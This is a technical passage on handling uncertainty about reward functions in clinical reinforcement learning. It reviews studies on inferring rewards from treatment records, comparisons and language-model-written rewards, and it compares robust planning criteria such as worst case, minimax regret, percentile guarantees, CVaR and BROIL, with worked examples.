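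The distribution can also be badly wrong. Suppose doctors gave the gentle regimen to seven of ten similar patients and the moderate one to the other three. With α = 1 and equal prior probability on weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the posterior probability of 0.3 is 99%. This is a good inference if the doctors chose the gentle regimen because they judged side effects to be that important. But if they followed an old hospital protocol, or overestimated how toxic the stronger regimens are, the posterior is concentrated on the wrong weight, and another thousand records from the same hospital would concentrate it further.

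Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) say in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* that clinical practice often violates the assumption of near-optimal decisions, because doctors differ in expertise, hospitals have their own protocols and patients vary. A lower α allows for random errors but doesn't correct systematic ones.

Inferred rewards also depend on the assumed discount factor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) estimates rewards from people's choices at the start of an illness, when they could work or stay at home, with or without seeing a doctor. With the reward for working without a visit set to zero, the estimated reward for staying at home without a visit is 0.18 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.43) with a discount factor of 0.90, but 0.86 (0.35 to 1.37) with a factor of 0.99.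 Neither interval includes uncertainty about the discount factor itself. The method produces one fitted reward with error bars, which a designer could turn into an approximate distribution.

A designer who can consult clinicians doesn't have to rely only on existing treatment records. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also describes an active version, in which the software picks the starting state for the expert's next demonstration to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. In medicine, the software could ask a doctor to demonstrate how to treat a hypothetical patient with kidney disease.

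### Keeping only the rewards that records can test

Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use past treatment only to screen the designer's reward coefficients, not to infer which reward the clinicians were pursuing. They reject any coefficients that fail either of two tests.

The consistency test compares past care with the best policy for the proposed coefficients w. If μ_b lists the feature totals in the records and μ the totals under that policy, the two returns must be within a factor Δc of each other:

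1/Δc ≤ (w · μ_b) / (w · μ) ≤ Δc

A policy with a very different return is more likely to mean that the designer forgot something than that every doctor was wrong. The evaluability test checks whether the records can support an estimate of the new policy's return. To pass, the lower confidence limit must be at least (1 − Δe) times the estimate. Coefficients that pass both tests are admissible. If the designer's coefficients fail, the software searches for the nearest ones that pass.

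Prasad and colleagues applied this method to weaning patients from mechanical ventilators, using records of 6,883 intensive care admissions. Each hour, the policy either keeps the patient on the ventilator or takes them off. The reward penalises more than 48 hours of ventilation, reinserting the breathing tube, and abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. They set Δc to 1.8 and Δe to 0.4. The method changed the weights of a naive reward that penalised only long ventilation from (1, 0, 0) to (0.72, 0.14, 0.14).

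They also measured the effective sample size, which is roughly how many equally informative cases the records provide for evaluating a policy.

| Starting weights (duration, tube replaced, vital signs) | Adjusted weights | Effective sample size before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 | 8 | 14 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −0.07, 0.77, 0.16 | 304 | 352 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.15, −0.21, 0.66 | 32 | 37 |
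| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.24, 0.51, 0.25 | 16 | 33 |

The number rose every time, but 14 is very few for a test set of 3,883 admissions. Some adjusted weights are also strange. For example, when the procedure started from vital signs alone, it gave replacing the tube a weight of −0.21, which rewards an event that everyone wants to avoid.

The admissible set reflects the doctors' habits. Most of the admissible weights had a large negative value on the duration penalty, so they favoured keeping patients on the ventilator for longer. Prasad and colleagues expected this, because clinicians tend to wean cautiously. All the records also came from patients who left hospital alive, so they include no weaning decisions that ended in death.

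Prasad and colleagues also set the discount factor to 0.9 per hour, so a penalty 48 hours away counts for about 0.6% of its full value. At the start of ventilation, the penalty for a long stay on the machine would therefore have almost no effect on the trained policy's decisions. Changing the weight on duration from 1 to 0.72 would change this very little.

The method yields a set of admissible rewards and one suggested reward from that set, but no probabilities. A designer could restrict a reward distribution to the admissible set, but this risks excluding reasonable patient values. A patient may hold values that past care ignored, or that call for a treatment doctors rarely gave, and those values would fail the tests for admissibility.

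### Comparisons of patient courses

People often find it easier to say which of two outcomes is better than to put numbers on either. The standard likelihood for such judgements is the Bradley–Terry model. If R₁ and R₂ are the returns of two patient courses, the probability that someone prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal returns give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

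Tan and colleagues applied this model to sepsis using grades from a language model instead of human comparisons of patients. They had the language model grade 25,370 intensive care stays in Boston from 1 to 5, based on the discharge summaries. In each pair of stays, the one with the higher grade counted as preferred. They then trained a neural network to assign a reward to each four-hour step, so that stays with higher grades had higher total rewards. Pairs had more weight when their grades were further apart and when their summaries were more relevant to sepsis treatment.

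On 150 summaries, the language model matched an individual clinician's grade exactly 72% of the time, about as often as two clinicians matched each other (74%). But the grading instructions already contained some value judgments. Grade 1 is a sudden death that doctors might have prevented, and grade 2 is a death after a long or inevitable decline, so the reward favours a slow death over a quick one, a ranking many patients would disagree with.

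To test the result, Tan and colleagues trained a treatment policy on each of several rewards with the same algorithm. They measured the gap between the doctors' doses and each policy's recommendations, and whether patients did worse when the gap was larger. The table shows the difference in outcome for each standard deviation increase in the gap.

| Reward used to train the policy | Days alive without organ support, out of 7 | Hours until shock resolved | Odds of death |
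|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | −0.84 | +7.8 | × 1.62 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.64 | +5.4 | × 1.65 |
| Survival only | −0.62 | +5.1 | × 1.65 |
| NEWS2 | −0.49 | +6.5 | × 1.36 |
| None (random doses) | +0.21 | −4.2 | × 0.99 |

The policy trained on summaries had the strongest link with recovery, and its link with survival was about as strong as those of the two best alternatives. Among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, the links with recovery were weaker (0.59 days and 5.6 hours) but still stronger than those for the other rewards.

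Tan and colleagues stress that these are associations, and the result for the random policy is a reason to take that caveat seriously. Patients whose doctors disagreed more with random doses recovered from shock about four hours sooner. Random doses can't be harmful advice in any consistent direction, so the measure must reflect something else, probably how ill the patients were. Doctors gave most patients little treatment, which is far from the average random dose, and patients who need little treatment recover quickly. A policy that favours low doses would likewise disagree most with the doctors of the sickest patients. The analysis adjusts for illness at the start of the stay but not for what happened later.

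The learned reward may have the same flaw. Sicker patients receive more drugs and have worse discharge summaries, so a network could learn that drugs are bad even where they helped. The study fits one reward, and Tan and colleagues leave modelling the uncertainty in the summaries to future work.

#### When patients and doctors disagree

A discharge summary records the doctor's view. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, tried to combine the judgements of doctors and the community. They describe an earlier survey about cholesterol drugs in which patients ranked the way they took the drug and how often they took it just below the risk of liver damage in importance, while doctors ranked those two features last of six.

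Their own study simulates 10,000 cases. Software predicts an outcome, such as whether a patient will take medication as prescribed, once from a community description of the case and once from a doctor's. It then combines the two predictions using a single weight, alpha, where an alpha of 1 uses only the community-based prediction. The researchers flipped some community labels at random and biased some doctors' labels towards "will take it". The software shifted alpha away from the less reliable group, but often too far. When only one group's labels were faulty, the learned alpha tended towards 0 or 1, although predictions were most accurate with alpha between about 0.4 and 0.6.

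The simulation doesn't capture the disagreement in the cholesterol survey. Each simulated case has one true outcome, so the groups can conflict only if somebody is mistaken, whereas patients who dislike injections aren't mistaken. The method also yields a single mixing weight rather than a distribution, and it predicts outcomes but doesn't choose treatments. A designer facing a conflict of values would do better to keep a separate distribution for each group.

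#### Comparing imagined patients

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) describes a method that uses comparisons without needing real patients, and without running a policy or simulator while learning the reward. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a short list of reward features and a plausible range for each. The software then generates hypothetical patient courses by drawing random feature totals from those ranges, and a person or a language model chooses the better of two courses.

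Each answer rules out some coefficients. With the three regimens, a doctor who prefers the aggressive one to the gentle one must put a weight above 0.5 on benefit. If she also prefers the moderate one to the aggressive one, her weight must be below 0.57. The software picks the next pair of treatment courses so that the remaining coefficients differ as much as possible in how they rank the two. The courses differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

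Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on insulin dosing, pandemic lockdowns and traffic control. They scored each learned reward by how well its ranking of 500 simulated courses matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In the insulin task, a language model made the comparisons using a realistic written description of the goals.

| Goal in the insulin task | Language model writes the reward directly | Language model compares imagined courses |
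|---|---|---|
| Lower health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Lower cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The averages come from only three runs, and writing the reward directly did better on one of the traffic goals. No human has made the comparisons yet. Tests used 1,000 or 2,000 simulated answers, far more than a busy specialist would agree to give, and some of the imagined courses may be medically impossible.

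The method outputs one set of coefficients, though it comes close to producing a distribution. To choose its next question, the software measures how much the remaining candidate sets differ, either across all those that fit the answers so far or across a collection of fitted models. It then discards this information. A designer could instead keep all the candidates and assign them probabilities.

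### Rewards written by language models

Asking a language model to write the reward function directly is quicker, but describing the goals carefully may not help much. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' first insulin task, the match with the true reward was 0.16 with no description of the goals and 0.21 with an extremely detailed one.

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, give the language model a structure to fill in. Their system, medR, came out in February 2026. A language model first chooses the clinical measurements that matter for a disease, and clinicians check its choices. It then writes several candidate reward functions of this form:

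r = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) − λ × (treatment intensity)

Φ is a health score that rises as the chosen measurements approach normal. It gives old measurements less weight and shrinks as the stay goes on. The system grades each candidate on how well its total reward tracks survival and stable organ function, how little it relies on old measurements, and how well it tracks improvement achieved with little treatment. It keeps the candidate that best balances the three.

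The health scores in the middle of a stay cancel out when the rewards are added up with the same discount factor γ. Over a stay of T steps, the return is

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state) − λ × (discounted total treatment)

The policy can't change the first state, so the reward trades off the patient's final health against the amount of treatment, with λ as the weight on treatment. The reward has no separate term for death. In a long stay, both γᵀ and the shrinking of Φ reduce the value of good health at the end, while treatment on the first day still receives its full penalty.

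Xu and colleagues tested medR on three problems and compared it with hand-written rewards. They scored the results with off-policy evaluation, where higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Task | Patients | Clinicians | Survival-only reward | Best hand-written reward | medR with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids and vasopressors for sepsis | 7,501 | −54.5 | −45.3 | −13.1 | −12.4 |
| Ventilator settings | 2,168 | −56.9 | −31.1 | −24.3 | −19.0 |
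| Dialysis dose | 857 | −87.6 | −35.0 | −35.0 | −34.7 |

Xu and colleagues report these results as gains of 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% over clinicians. These percentages are not very meaningful, because the scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every sepsis score would leave the differences unchanged but raise the gain from 77% to 93%. Comparing medR with other rewards is more informative. For sepsis, a hand-written reward using only the SOFA score did nearly as well as medR. For dialysis, medR (95% interval −52.7 to −16.5) scored about the same as a reward for survival alone. medR was clearly better than the other rewards only for ventilation.

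DeepSeek-R1, a different language model that was not used in training, generated the scoring reward. This is better than scoring medR with its own reward, but the two language models may have learned similar ideas of good care from similar texts. A high score shows only that the policy does well under DeepSeek-R1's reward. The clinicians scored very poorly under it in all three tasks, which could mean that they treat patients badly or that the reward omits something they care about.

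medR's output is a point estimate, however well it scores. The system writes several candidate rewards and keeps only one, which fixes λ and the weight on every measurement for the whole population. Automation makes these coefficients easier to produce but no more certain. A designer could keep every candidate as a list of possible rewards, but their spread would reflect how much one language model's answers vary between attempts, and patients could differ far more than that. Before using the list as a reward distribution, she would need to reweight it with evidence about people, such as their answers to comparisons.

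## Computing a treatment policy with a guarantee over rewards

As the example with three patient groups showed, return is linear in the coefficients. If the software maximises average return, a reward distribution therefore leads to the same plan as a point estimate set at its mean:

E[w · μ(π)] = E[w] · μ(π)

A designer could interview five specialists, fit a curve to each one's answers and estimate every correlation, and still get the same plan she would get from the means alone. For example, with the specialist's curve for w, the moderate regimen has the best average return, 2.05, whether the standard deviation is 0.15 or 0.01.

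The result holds only for a policy that stays fixed. If the software can learn about a patient's coefficients during treatment, for instance by asking how bad the nausea was after the first cycle, a wider distribution leaves more to learn and can change the plan even when the goal is to maximize average reward.

For a fixed policy, the spread of the distribution matters only if the criterion depends on the lowest returns or on regret, not just on the average. The table applies several criteria to the three patient groups from the earlier example, which have weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and make up 30%, 40% and 30% of patients. The best regimen in each row is in bold.

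| Criterion | Aggressive | Moderate | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return over all patients | 1.54 | **1.83** | 1.12 |
| Return of the worst-off group | −2.6 | −0.7 | **0.2** |
| Average return over the worst-off 30% of patients | −2.6 | −0.7 | **0.2** |
| Return that at least 70% of patients reach | 1.0 | **1.5** | 1.0 |
| Largest regret in any group (lower is better) | 2.8 | **1.6** | 4.2 |

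Every row uses the same medical predictions and the same distribution over w, but the best regimen differs between rows. Choosing a criterion is a further value judgement about how much harm to a few patients is justified by a gain for the rest.

### Planning with treatment frequencies

The Bellman equation finds the best policy by working backwards from state to state. A guarantee describes the return of a whole policy under many rewards at once, and software usually can't compute it one state at a time. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, studied uncertain transition probabilities with known rewards, which they call the most difficult case. They proved that, within a broad class of criteria, working backwards is valid only for the average, the worst case and the best case.

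When only the rewards are uncertain, another formulation avoids this obstacle. Instead of choosing an action in each state, the software chooses frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a patient is in state s and receives treatment a, and let p₀(s′) be the probability of starting in state s′. The frequencies must satisfy a balance equation for every state s′:

Σₐ x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a), with x ≥ 0

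The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts patients who start there plus patients who arrive from the previous step. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) explain in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* that any x satisfying these equations corresponds to a policy. That policy gives treatment a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, b) over all treatments b.

The return is r · x, the sum of each state-treatment pair's reward times its frequency. Ordinary planning maximises r · x subject to the balance equations. This is a linear program, since the objective and constraints are all linear, and standard software solves very large linear programs quickly. The hypertension model, with ten health conditions and 21 treatments, would need only 210 frequencies for a patient whose risk factors stayed fixed.

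Take an invented patient who starts out ill. Each month, treatment cures the illness with probability 0.5 and watching cures it with probability 0.2. A cure is permanent, and γ is 0.9. Let T and W be the frequencies of treating and watching while the patient is ill. The balance equation is

T + W = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5T + 0.8W), or 0.55T + 0.28W = 1

Always treating gives T = 1.82 and W = 0, while always watching gives T = 0 and W = 3.57. Treating with probability 34% at each visit while the patient is ill gives the point halfway between them, T = 0.91 and W = 1.79. Tossing a coin once at the start to choose between always treating and always watching gives the same frequencies, so the two plans have the same expected return under every possible reward.

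Like the achievable feature totals, the achievable frequencies do not depend on the rewards, so uncertain rewards are much easier to plan for than uncertain transitions. Maximising the average return over several candidate reward functions takes a single ordinary linear program, but with several fixed candidate transition models even this is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in its size.

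### The worst case and the largest regret

Suppose a designer can say which rewards are possible but not how likely each one is. Let R be the set of possible rewards. The worst-case criterion maximises the return under the least favourable of them:

maximise over x the smallest value of r · x for r in R

If R is a list of reward vectors, maximising the worst-case return is still a linear program. The software maximises a number y subject to rᵢ · x ≥ y for every vector rᵢ on the list. Chen and Bowling point out that this criterion makes no sense for a normal distribution, which has no lower limit. If a distribution does have a lower limit, the criterion uses only the set of possible rewards and ignores their probabilities.

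Worst-case plans are often very cautious. Suppose a hospital treats the three patient groups and also a few patients who do badly on every regimen, with a return of −9.9 on the gentle one and −10 on the other two. The worst-case criterion then selects the gentle regimen because these patients' return is 0.1 higher on it, no matter how much everyone else would have gained from a stronger treatment.

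Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, recommend minimising the largest regret instead. A policy then loses points under a reward only if some other policy would have done better under that same reward:

minimise over x the largest value of r · g − r · x for r in R

Here g holds the frequencies of the best policy for r. Patients who do badly on every regimen no longer determine the plan, because their regret is at most 0.1. If the smallest achievable maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ in expected return, whichever reward in R is true. In the example, the moderate regimen has a bound of 1.6, which comes from the patients with w = 0.8.

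The computation is simple for a list of rewards. The software solves one ordinary MDP per reward to find its best return, then solves a single linear program that minimises δ subject to one regret constraint per reward. A continuous range of coefficients contains infinitely many rewards, and the problem becomes NP-hard. Regan and Boutilier first solve the linear program with a few constraints. They then search for the reward under which the resulting policy has the most regret, add it as a constraint and solve again, until the search finds no reward with regret above δ.

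The search is the slow step because it needs a 0-or-1 variable for every combination of state and action. When Regan and Boutilier let these variables take fractional values, the computation became far faster, and the error in the minimax regret averaged well under 10% on random test problems.

The difficulty depends more on the number of reward coefficients than on the number of patient states. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), Regan and Boutilier listed every policy that is best for at least one possible reward, because only these policies can determine the largest regret. The table gives averages over 20 random problems with 64 states.

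| Dimensions of the reward | Policies that are best for some reward | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

In a separate test with a fixed reward structure, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of such policies only from about 3 to 11. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, later found these policies orders of magnitude faster by moving between neighbouring regions of the reward space. The algorithm's running time still grows in proportion to the number of policies. Finding them is therefore feasible for a treatment reward with three or four coefficients, but may not be for one with a separate coefficient for each of a dozen side effects.

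Regret also helps identify which coefficients matter. Regan and Boutilier simulated a user who answered yes-or-no questions about whether a reward was above some value. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, fewer than 100 questions on average reduced the largest possible regret to zero. At that point, 68% of the initial uncertainty, measured as the total length of the ranges, remained, but most of it had no effect on which policy was best.

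### A guarantee for a stated share of rewards

Neither criterion uses the probabilities in a reward distribution. The percentile guarantee does. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study policies that maximise a value y which the return must reach with a stated probability:

maximise y subject to P(r · x ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε

With ε = 0.1, this is a 90% guarantee. If the distribution describes variation between patients, 90% of them get an expected return of at least y, measured with their own coefficients. If it describes uncertainty about one correct set of coefficients, the policy's expected return is at least y with 90% probability.

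Delage and Mannor found that some versions of this problem are easy to solve and others are "highly intractable". For general distributions, the problem is NP-hard. The hard part is deciding which rewards to leave out. With 100 surveyed patients and a 90% guarantee, the software may leave out any ten patients' rewards. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose those ten, and each can lead to a different best policy.

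If the rewards follow a normal distribution, there is nothing to choose, because each policy's return is normal too and its lower percentiles lie a known number of standard deviations below its mean. Let r̄ be the mean reward vector and Σ the covariance matrix of the rewards. The guaranteed value is

r̄ · x − Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) × ‖Σ^½ x‖

The objective is the average return minus a penalty for depending on uncertain coefficients. The penalty is Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) times ‖Σ^½ x‖, the standard deviation of the return. For a 90% guarantee, Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is 1.28. For any guarantee above 50%, maximising the objective is a second-order cone program, which extends a linear program by allowing the length of a vector as a term. Ruan and colleagues note that commercial solvers handle such programs efficiently.

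The table applies the formula to the specialist's curve for w, which has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Guarantee | Aggressive | Moderate | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.90 | **2.05** | 1.20 |
| 70% | 0.48 | **1.18** | 0.89 |
| 90% | −1.56 | −0.06 | **0.43** |
| 95% | −2.54 | −0.66 | **0.21** |

The moderate regimen has the highest guaranteed return at guarantee levels up to about 79%, and the gentle regimen has the highest above that. At the 90% level, only the gentle regimen guarantees a better return than no treatment.

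With a single uncertain weight w, a designer could get the same plan by fixing w at a cautious estimate of 0.36. Every regimen's return rises with w, and w has a 90% chance of exceeding 0.36 according to the curve, so each regimen's 90% guarantee is its return at that weight. With several coefficients, no single cautious estimate chosen in advance would work, because which errors are harmful depends on the policy. A regimen that causes a lot of nausea is worse than it appears if she has underrated nausea, and one that leaves the tumour larger is worse than it appears if she has underrated tumour control. The covariance term penalises each policy for the errors that would hurt that policy.

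A serious weakness of the percentile guarantee is that it places no limit on how low the returns can be for patients outside the stated share. In the example with three groups, the moderate regimen guarantees 70% of patients a return of at least 1.5, and would still do so if the other 30% had a return of −70 instead of −0.7. A small change in the share can also change the result abruptly. If the designer asks for 71% instead of 70%, the guarantee has to include some patients with w = 0.3, so the best regimen becomes the gentle one and the guaranteed return drops from 1.5 to 0.2.

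### Averaging over the worst share

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) counts the returns that the percentile guarantee leaves out, by averaging the return over a stated worst share of the rewards. If α = 0.9, the average covers the worst 10%. For a list of rewards, software can calculate CVaR as

CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − E[ max(0, σ − return) ] / (1 − α) ]

The formula starts with a target σ and subtracts the average shortfall below it across all patients, divided by the tail size, 1 − α. For the moderate regimen with α = 0.7, σ = 1.5 gives the maximum. Only the patients with w = 0.3, who are 30% of the total, fall short of this target, by 2.2 points. The result is 1.5 − (0.3 × 2.2)/0.3 = −0.7, which matches the table of criteria.

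The formula looks roundabout, but it removes the need to decide in advance which rewards belong to the tail. Brown and colleagues use it to turn the problem into a linear program. Given reward vectors rᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, the software chooses the frequencies x, the target σ and a shortfall zᵢ for each reward:

maximise σ − Σ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α) subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢ · x, zᵢ ≥ 0 and the balance equations

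This accepts a reward distribution of any shape, as long as the designer can draw samples from it.

CVaR is never higher than the percentile guarantee for the same share, so it is more demanding, and a policy with a good CVaR also has a good percentile guarantee. For the specialist's normal curve, averaging over the worst 10% gives −2.84 for the aggressive regimen, −0.85 for the moderate one and 0.15 for the gentle one. A 96% percentile guarantee would give the same values.

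However, CVaR is harder to estimate from a small sample because it depends on rare, extreme values. Ruan and colleagues simulated a choice between two actions, one of which was always better by a fixed amount, with 1,000 random rewards for each. Choosing by the estimated 10th percentile picked the better action more often than choosing by the estimated CVaR, and the gap grew as extreme rewards became more common.

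### Mixing the average with the tail

A plan that considers only the tail can sacrifice a lot for most patients to gain a little for a few. Xu and Mannor addressed a similar problem with the worst case. They showed how to compute every efficient compromise between a policy's performance under the expected model and its worst-case performance when only the rewards are uncertain. Brown and colleagues instead combine the average return with CVaR in a method called BROIL (Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning):

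maximise λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 gives the best policy for the mean reward, and setting λ = 0 gives the best policy for the tail alone. In the example with three groups and a worst share of 30%, the gentle regimen is best when λ is below about 0.56 and the moderate regimen is best above it. The problem is still a linear program, so a designer can solve it for many values of λ and show clinicians the policies side by side. But λ is one more coefficient that somebody has to choose by hand, and few clinicians would have a firm opinion about whether it should be 0.5 or 0.6.

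BROIL can also measure a policy against a baseline by subtracting the demonstrator's return from the policy's return under the same reward. In a hospital, the natural baseline would be the care doctors already give, and treatment records could supply its feature totals. The program then protects patients against rewards under which the new policy would do worse than current care.

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on two small problems, neither of them medical. The first was deciding when to replace parts in a factory's ageing machines. The model has four states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The cost of replacing parts follows a normal distribution. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and this risk grows as the machine ages. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions and set α to 0.99.

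With λ = 1, the policy never replaced any parts. With λ = 0, it always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before that. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the CVaR with a small loss in average return. Preventive treatment involves a similar trade-off between a modest burden now and a small chance of a very large one later. The tail contained only 20 of the 2,000 sampled rewards, so another sample might have given somewhat different replacement probabilities.

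The other problem was a grid of white and red squares with unknown costs. The single demonstration crossed only white squares on its way to the exit and did not show what to do in the top right corner, where the shortest route runs through red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior distribution and set α to 0.95. The best policy for the mean reward took the shortcut through the red squares. With λ = 0, the most cautious setting, the version that uses the demonstrator as a baseline avoided red completely. The version that uses the policy's own return still crossed one red square, because the detour was longer and white squares might be costly too. Equally cautious policies can therefore differ, depending on whether they are meant to avoid low returns or to avoid doing worse than current practice.

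BROIL did better than two earlier methods on average return and CVaR in the grid. The comparison used the same 2,000 rewards that BROIL had optimised against, so it confirms that the program works as intended but doesn't show how the policy performs under a true reward. Brown and colleagues write that BROIL "does not guarantee safety".

A grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes to solve on a laptop, which is fast enough for many treatment models. The balance equations treat the transition probabilities as exact, so the designer also needs a transition model they trust, which is a harder requirement to meet. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this requirement in prostate cancer treatment. Its method protects treatment against errors in PSA measurements, the blood marker readings that guide dosing, and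 in the model of how patients respond. That model may be wrong because its parameters come from a small group of patients and tumours can develop new resistance during treatment.

### Choosing how much each percentile counts

The average, the percentile guarantee and CVaR are special cases of a family that Chen and Bowling call percentile measures. A percentile measure ranks all possible versions of a patient's MDP from the one in which a policy does worst to the one in which it does best, and assigns a weight to each position in the ranking. The chosen policy is the one with the highest weighted total. The average weights every position equally. CVaR gives equal weight to the positions in the worst share and none to the others. A percentile guarantee puts all its weight on a single position.

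Chen and Bowling proved that software can find a nearly optimal policy efficiently if the weight never increases from worse positions to better ones. The average, the worst case and CVaR meet this condition, but the percentile guarantee gives no weight to positions below the chosen percentile, so it fails the condition and can neglect the patients who do worst. They suspect that a form of the condition is also necessary, but they do not prove this.

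They also propose a way to set the weights, the k-of-N measure, which draws N versions of the MDP at random and scores a policy by its average return in the k versions where it does worst. The 1-of-1 measure is the ordinary average, and 1-of-10 is much more cautious. For the three patient groups, 1-of-2 means drawing two patients at random and scoring each regimen by the patient who does worse. The gentle regimen scores 0.70, the moderate one 0.68, and the aggressive one −0.35. A clinician may find it easier to think about the worse-off of two patients than to choose a value for α or λ.

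Chen and Bowling compute the policy by treating the problem as a game. An opponent sees N randomly drawn MDPs and picks the k that are worst for the current policy. The software then adjusts the policy to do better in one of these, and the two steps repeat many times. When only the rewards are uncertain and the software does not observe them during treatment, the policy needs to depend only on the patient's current state and the time left. When transitions are uncertain too, the patient's history gives information about how they respond, so the best policy may depend on all of it. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of decisions, which restricts the method to short treatments, though many adaptive treatment trials have only two or three decision points.

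Chen and Bowling tested three measures in the simulated day of insulin dosing described earlier. The model has nine states, each combining blood glucose with meal size, and three possible doses. The rewards follow a normal distribution, and sensitivity to insulin depends on a random factor between 1 and 5. The 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 policies gave better results than the average-based policy in sampled versions of the model where patients did badly, and worse results in those where patients did well.

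Both measures concentrate on roughly the worst fifth of cases, but they led to different policies. The 10-of-50 measure has a sharper cut-off near the 20th percentile. Its policy gained slightly more for the worst fifth than the 1-of-5 policy did, and lost more in the best cases. The model is too simple to guide real dosing, but this is the closest to a medical test in this section. Because both rewards and transitions vary, the test does not isolate the benefit of protecting against uncertain rewards.

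### Learning a cautious policy in a simulator

A linear program needs a finite list of states and actions and known transition probabilities. A simulator such as the one for givinostat dosing has continuous drug levels and blood counts instead. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapted BROIL to such problems. Their method, PG-BROIL, improves a policy by small steps, and each step has four parts:

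1. Run the current policy in the simulator to produce a set of courses.
2. Score every course under each candidate reward, and average the scores to estimate the policy's return under that reward.
3. Find the target σ that separates the worst share of rewards from the rest.
4. Change the policy so that actions which do well become more likely, with extra weight on the rewards in the worst share.

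With α = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, a reward in the worst share has 11 times as much influence as an equally probable reward outside it. When λ = 0, rewards outside the worst share have no influence. The method needs no more simulated courses than ordinary training, because the software can score the same courses under every reward. However, the method has to try out each new version of the policy, so it suits a simulator and can't learn directly from old hospital records.

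Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL on balancing a pole on a cart, steering, controlling a robot arm, collecting rubbish and playing a boxing video game. In the steering task, crossing a grey area shortened the route and was slightly beneficial on average, but it carried a 5% chance of losing 500 points. The policy drove straight through the area when λ was high and almost entirely around it when λ was low. Training became unstable when λ was close to zero, and the policy for λ = 0 had a worse average return and CVaR than the one for λ = 0.2. A designer who wants a lot of caution might therefore get a more cautious policy with λ slightly above zero than with λ = 0.

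The rubbish-collecting task shows that protecting against uncertainty can also improve ordinary performance. The software learned a reward distribution from only three comparisons between human demonstrations. These comparisons did not establish whether people valued picking up rubbish or simply staying in the white area where the rubbish was. A policy trained on the mean reward collected 1.6 pieces on average, partly because the mean gave the two features similar weights. PG-BROIL, which used the same method to infer the distribution, collected 8.4 pieces and spent less time in the area it was supposed to avoid. Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of λ, 0.8, so part of the lead may come from that choice. A hospital could not choose λ by testing several values on its patients.

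### When the best plan is a lottery

Many of these programs can return a mixed policy, which chooses between treatments at random with stated probabilities. An ordinary MDP never needs one, because the highest return always occurs at a corner of the achievable set, and each corner is a policy without randomness. Regret and CVaR make the objective nonlinear, so the best point can lie between corners. In the machine test, for example, BROIL's most cautious policy randomized whether to replace parts in two of the four states.

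Mixing policies helps when they do worst under different rewards. In the three-group example, the aggressive regimen has its largest regret for patients with w = 0.3, and the moderate regimen has its largest regret for patients with w = 0.8. Giving the aggressive regimen with probability 20% and the moderate one with probability 80% lowers the largest expected regret from 1.6 to 1.28. Mixing does not improve CVaR in this example, because all three regimens have their lowest returns for the same patients.

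A doctor would have good reasons to object to such a plan. Two patients with the same condition and test results would get different treatments, and she could give neither a medical reason for the difference. Also, 1.28 is the average regret before the draw. Among patients with w = 0.3, one in five would get the aggressive regimen and have a regret of 2.8. The plan would raise that group's average regret from 0.9 to 1.28 in order to lower the average for patients with w = 0.8 from 1.6 to 1.28.

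The case for a lottery is stronger when the distribution describes uncertainty about a single correct weight for all patients. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients and one of the three values is correct, but nobody knows which. Giving everyone the moderate regimen risks an average loss of 1.6 per patient. Giving 200 of them the aggressive regimen instead limits the average loss to 1.28. Clinical trials also assign treatments at random, but their patients agree to it and the knowledge gained helps later patients. A lottery that only hedges against doubt about values would not produce that knowledge.

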